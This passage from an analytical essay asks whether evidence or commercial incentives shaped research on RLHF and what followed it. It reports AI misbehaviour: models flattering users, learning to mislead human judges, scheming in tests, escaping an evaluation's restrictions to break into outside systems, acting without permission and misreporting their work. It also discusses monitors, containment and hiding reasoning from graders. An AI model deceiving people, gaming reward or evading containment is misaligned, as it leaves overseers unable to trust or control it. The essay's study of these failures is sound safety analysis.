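Access to compute also affected what researchers inside the companies could study. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said RLHF would not be enough for this. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

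If OpenAI had chosen its research only to meet product demand, it would have had little reason to promise a fifth of its compute. The promise was smaller than it sounded, though, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had at the time, and the company kept buying more. If its total had quadrupled, the promised amount would have been only a twentieth of the new total. A public promise also helps with hiring and reputation whether or not the company keeps it.

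Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had come second to products. A few days later, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share of compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

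Leike was explaining why he had left OpenAI, so his account may be one-sided, but Fortune's report supports his claim about compute. If both are accurate, OpenAI was willing to announce research that customers didn't need but much less willing to give it scarce processors. RLHF for ChatGPT did not have this problem. This is good evidence that incentives affected how far people at OpenAI could get beyond RLHF, but it is little evidence of why they had taken it up.

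Leike joined Anthropic the same month and said he would continue to work on scalable oversight. When a researcher changes employers to keep his topic, the employer's incentives probably didn't determine the topic. Anthropic was selling its own chatbot by then, so he hadn't left commercial AI, but he could have stayed at OpenAI and worked on something its leaders valued more.

### Did conferences and citations reward RLHF?

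Researchers might also have chosen RLHF because papers on it were easy to publish or likely to be cited. To test this, we would need to know how many RLHF papers appeared each year, how many others conferences rejected, and how often people cited RLHF papers compared with similar papers on other topics.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of reinforcement learning papers at five conferences rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, with faster growth in 2024 and 2025. It suggests that RLHF and research on reasoning in language models helped cause the acceleration. But the count also includes papers on robots, games, and models that learn from answers a computer can check, so it doesn't show how many papers were about RLHF.

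Counting RLHF papers by keyword is difficult because researchers kept changing their terms. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes this problem in its citation analysis. Researchers settled on a common vocabulary for reward models only recently, so the analysis had to include general terms such as "policy", which risked counting too many papers. After the first 300 results for each year, the search returned too many irrelevant papers to be useful.

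*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites papers on learning from preferences that several of the largest conferences accepted in 2024 and 2025. But a list of accepted papers doesn't show that a paper on preferences had a better chance of acceptance than one on agent foundations. If conferences accepted a quarter of the papers on each topic but received a hundred times as many on preferences, they would also accept a hundred times as many on preferences. ICLR, one of these conferences, makes rejected submissions public, so researchers could compare acceptance rates by topic there.

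The evidence on citations is better. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, and papers on alignment and testing accounted for much of the lead. The real gap is wider because the data omit the InstructGPT paper's citations, about 13,000, which would have raised OpenAI's total for generative AI from about 17,700 to more than 30,000.

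Much of the reward in citations came from working at a company rather than from choosing a particular topic. When Strauss and colleagues allowed for topic, a company paper still had around a 9% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper. Someone who wanted citations therefore had a reason to get a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, where knowing RLHF would have helped, but less reason to work on RLHF at a university.

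Tables of results, which may have helped RLHF papers with reviewers, also became easier to produce. Silva found that 94% of safety papers used automated measures, compared with 69% of ethics papers, and that only about 1% were studies of people. A student with an open model, a public set of comparisons and GPT-4 as the judge could produce a table of results in a few days without asking people to judge the outputs.

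## 2022 to 2026: how researchers responded to evidence of RLHF's limits

By 2023, RLHF had enough documented failures that observers could see whether researchers would work on the problems it couldn't solve or mainly fix the faults that customers noticed.

We can't learn much about the founders from how they responded to evidence of RLHF's limits. They already saw RLHF as a first step, so later failures can't have prompted their plans to move on. The behaviour of companies and of researchers who took it up later is more informative.

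### Faults that more care could fix

In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues divided the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which developers could solve by improving RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF.

One tractable problem arose when researchers tried to train a robotic hand to grasp an object by asking people to judge flat images of its attempts. People couldn't see depth, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. A second camera angle might have shown the difference. Casper and colleagues also classed careless mistakes, unrepresentative labellers and labellers who deliberately teach bad behaviour as tractable problems.

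More information doesn't always help. In another experiment, people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Casper and colleagues considered this kind of problem fundamental, along with the fact that people can be fooled. A reward model learns what people approve of, so if people approve of a false answer, training makes similar false answers more likely.

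The 2023 survey "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" divides RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones, but it acknowledges that the line between them is soft and that better RLHF can reduce even the fundamental problems. It also recommends adding other safeguards. A researcher who accepted the whole survey could therefore keep using RLHF while studying those safeguards, so RLHF's continued use doesn't show that researchers ignored its faults.

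The survey had 32 authors, none of whom listed OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind as an employer. Two of them, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Another, David Krueger, had co-written the 2018 paper that proposed reward modelling as a general approach to alignment. Researchers whose employers didn't sell chatbots were freer to publish a list of RLHF's failures, as the incentive explanation predicts. But company researchers had already reported several of those failures.

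### Why models flatter

In research on language models, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four tasks and found sycophancy in all five. In one task, the user questioned a correct answer, which tested whether the assistant would back down. In another, the user mentioned liking or disliking a piece of writing before asking for comments on it.

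The researchers then looked for the cause of sycophancy in existing data in which people had compared responses. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and training against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they published this fault in the method behind Claude even though the company was already selling it.

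RLHF is only part of the cause of sycophancy. Casper and colleagues noted that models show some sycophancy before any human feedback, and that nobody knew how much RLHF added. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined this by testing 13 saved versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training: the original model, after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferences, and the final release.

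Researchers found that models with no training beyond pretraining hardly ever dropped a stated answer when a user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. This included versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so developers wouldn't remove the behaviour just by going back to imitating example responses. When the user named an alternative, most of the further-trained models also gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. A person open to correction would usually defend the high-confidence answers more.

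How bad this is depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers measured it in five different ways and never checked whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. Some deference is sensible, and a model may be right to change its answer when a pharmacist corrects it about a dose. The evidence of sycophancy is strongest where researchers know the correct answer and the user gives no reason for objecting.

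### Convincing people of wrong answers

A model can also get approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether ordinary RLHF teaches this without anyone intending it. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

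RLHF made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. After the training, people were about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer to a question about a passage, and about 18 points more likely to accept a wrong program.

People with a whole afternoon would have caught more of the errors, but labellers rarely have that long. Casper and colleagues point out that companies often pay labellers per example, which encourages them to hurry. The researchers also knew the right answers to these tasks. On a task where nobody does, rising approval would look like progress even if the answers were not improving.

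In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect reward with one the model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose this time, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The new reward did not train the model to explain its answers, so people often marked themselves as unsure about them.

This comparison suggests that the fault was in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself. It also suggests that a company that picked models by how much people approved of them could reject the more accurate one.

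### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced much the same choice in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on the 25th and began withdrawing the update on the 28th. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

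A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let $w$ be the weight on user ratings, so that the total reward is

$$R=(1-w)\,r_{\text{main}}+w\,r_{\text{user}}$$

Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 2.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on the reward based on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 1.2 and 1.4. With no weight on user ratings, the candid answer scores 0.8 higher. With equal weights, the candid answer totals 1.1 and the flattering one 1.3, so training favours flattery. This happens once the weight on user ratings, $w$, exceeds 0.4, even if the main reward itself is unchanged.

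Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues had published their results 18 months earlier and OpenAI had its own research on related problems.

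This is good evidence that customers' approval could outweigh other evidence in a product decision. It doesn't show that researchers ignored the problem, since they had studied it but their work hadn't reached the people making the decision. The failure also wasn't one of RLHF as Christiano and colleagues had designed it, with labellers following instructions. Customers pressing a button judge for themselves, right after reading the answer and before acting on any advice.

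OpenAI kept using human feedback when it repaired GPT‑4o. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI later added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when users liked the model. Evidence and incentives both predict a repair of this kind, because the fault had become public and users would eventually suffer from it. Fixing a fault that users liked and never noticed would have been clearer evidence of OpenAI's motives.

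### Safety scores that rise with capability

If models did better on safety tests after RLHF became standard, that might not mean RLHF had made them safer. Ren and colleagues (2024) questioned this kind of inference in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks and checked whether the scores simply followed the models' general ability. Dan Hendrycks, an early source of the capabilities objection to RLHF, was a coauthor.

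They first gave each model a capability score. Different ability tests use different scales, so they standardised the results and combined them by principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted total that best captures how the models differ. If $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardised result on test $j$ and $v_j$ is the weight on that test, the capability score is

$$c_i=\sum_j v_j z_{ij}$$

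They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. For $n$ models without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If they instead rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 on another safety test, the correlation is −0.3, so a developer couldn't expect to improve on that test just by building a more capable model.

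Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlated highly with both capability and training compute. OpenAI had tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains, and proposed that safety research aim at goals separable from general capability.

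A benchmark can measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers about drugs, which benefits patients whether we call it capability or safety. The companies with the most capable models may also have spent the most on safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability alone had no effect on the scores. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, because random scores would also have a correlation of about zero.

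The result is also hard to apply to RLHF because Ren and colleagues compared different models, not the same model before and after training. OpenAI's labellers had preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 a hundred times its size, so RLHF could raise a score without making the model larger.

Researchers could address this by measuring a model's capability and safety before and after RLHF. Suppose that, across models without RLHF, each extra point of capability goes with 0.8 points on a safety test. If RLHF raises a model's capability by 2 points and its safety score by 5, the capability gain would account for 1.6 of the 5, and the other 3.4 might be a separate effect of RLHF. *Safetywashing* means that people who relied on rising benchmark scores had weaker evidence for RLHF than they may have thought, but it doesn't show that RLHF's safety gains were illusory.

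### What the researchers worked on next

Scalable oversight extends RLHF as Christiano had planned and directly addresses the problem of missed errors. But if people miss over half of the critical errors unaided and find 50% more with a model's criticisms, as in OpenAI's experiment, they will still miss more than a quarter.

Leike and his colleagues took up scalable oversight, but most researchers who came later did not, because it remained a small topic at the main conferences.

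Researchers replaced some human labellers with AI systems. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, researchers wrote a list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. In the first stage, a model used a principle to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model used a principle to choose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained the reward model on those choices.

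An AI judge can give a probability where a labeller gives a single choice. If it thinks B is better than A with probability $p$, and $\Delta$ is B's score minus A's, the reward model's loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$. For $p=0.8$, the gap $\Delta$ is about 1.4, so the scores end up closer together than they would if the judge were certain.

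AI feedback changes the source of some of the judgements, but the rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF, and Anthropic still used human comparisons to train the model to be helpful. The standard becomes easier to inspect, because anyone can read the principles. But a model that has learned from people to favour confident answers may pass on that bias when it gives feedback. AI feedback is also much cheaper than paying labellers, so we can't infer much from its adoption about whether researchers were responding to RLHF's faults or to its cost.

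Interpretability departs further from RLHF because it doesn't require researchers to trust a model's answers. In principle, it could catch a model that tells people what they want to hear. But it usually leaves the training method in place, so it serves as a check on RLHF rather than a replacement. It also isn't evidence that RLHF's faults changed people's minds, because interpretability was already the largest safety topic at the main conferences in 2020.

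Evaluations for dangerous behaviour fit the evidence-driven explanation better. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI developed the tests with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, and they found behaviour consistent with scheming in several companies' leading models, though only in controlled tests. OpenAI expects scheming to emerge when training makes a model trade off competing objectives.

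InstructGPT's developers had not tested for this kind of deception. By 2025 a company that sold models was testing for it and publishing the results, along with an early training method for reducing it. The tests measure the risks that first led safety researchers to study human feedback, but they don't replace RLHF.

### Rewards that a computer can check

By 2025, reinforcement learning had become central to training, and much of it rewarded answers that a program could check, such as code that passed its tests or correct solutions to mathematics problems.

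When a program can check a model's answers, developers can use reinforcement learning without human feedback. This solves the problem that Wen and colleagues had found, because a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. It doesn't help with tasks like writing a letter of condolence, because no program can check whether the letter is good. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used checkable rewards for mathematics and code in its R1 model of January 2025, but still used reward models to capture people's preferences on open-ended requests.

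OpenAI used a similar mixture of rewards for GPT-4o. Human preference, which had been the whole reward apart from the KL penalty in the 2020 summarisation work, was now one part of it.

Some safety researchers had supported human feedback partly to keep laboratories from using checkable rewards, but laboratories adopted them anyway. Customer demand explains the companies' decision fairly well, since checkable rewards made models much better at mathematics and programming, which customers pay for. There is little sign that the companies were responding to RLHF's critics.

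Models can also exploit checkable rewards by using a flaw in the checking program to pass a test, just as the Atari agents exploited their reward models. People still have to use their judgement, but they do so earlier, when they decide what the program should check.

### Alignment training as one safeguard among several

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because nobody can yet make equally rigorous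 arguments about AI's risks.

OpenAI's guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI treats alignment training as the first line of defence. Much of it aims to avoid accidentally rewarding cheating. Developers should check their data, penalise models that exploit a test, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

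OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. A model that lost reward for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing it down. Training against a judge can teach a model to fool the judge, a danger Wen and colleagues had shown with human judges.

If alignment training fails, containment is supposed to limit the damage and monitoring is supposed to alert someone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company therefore trains its leading models without live internet access and relies most on isolation and monitoring during training. Alignment matters more once people start using a model and it has access to more of the world.

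OpenAI now builds separate defences against escape, much as the problem-specific approach would have recommended. This is a large change from 2018, when Leike and colleagues hoped a good reward might deal with side effects, escape and resistance to shutdown together. Other companies had moved in the same direction by 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of the laboratories' plans, quotes a commitment to make an affirmative case that a developer has identified the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

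OpenAI changed its guidelines after a serious failure, as we would expect of people who respond to evidence. But the failure was also expensive and public, so a company that cared only about its business would have had to respond too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), praises the list of safeguards but thinks that implementing all of them still wouldn't make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at harm as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

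### The rewards for working on RLHF's successors

Researchers who moved from RLHF to newer topics may have been responding to new incentives. To release a model, a company needs evaluations that satisfy regulators and customers. It can use interpretability research to attract staff, and better oversight to find bugs in the code its models write. By 2026 there were jobs and grants in all three areas.

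A shift towards RLHF's unsolved problems is a weaker test of researchers' motives if working on those problems also brings jobs and funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shift has a probability of 0.8 if evidence drives researchers and 0.3 if product demand does. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.7. Jobs and funding in the new topics might raise the second probability to 0.6, which would lower the ratio to about 1.3.

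Warnings about danger can also help a company's business. The Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, who says that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held" but that commercial considerations matter too. Large American companies face cheaper competitors whose models anyone can download, and strict rules could protect the large companies. Von Thun is discussing legislation, but a company that wants such rules also has a reason to fund research into the dangers they would address.

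A decision that costs the company money would be better evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The new model sometimes misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Earlier in the decade, companies had mostly released the model that users preferred, so holding one back for these faults looks like a response to evidence. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman described the decision as the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users, and that OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further with reinforcement learning.
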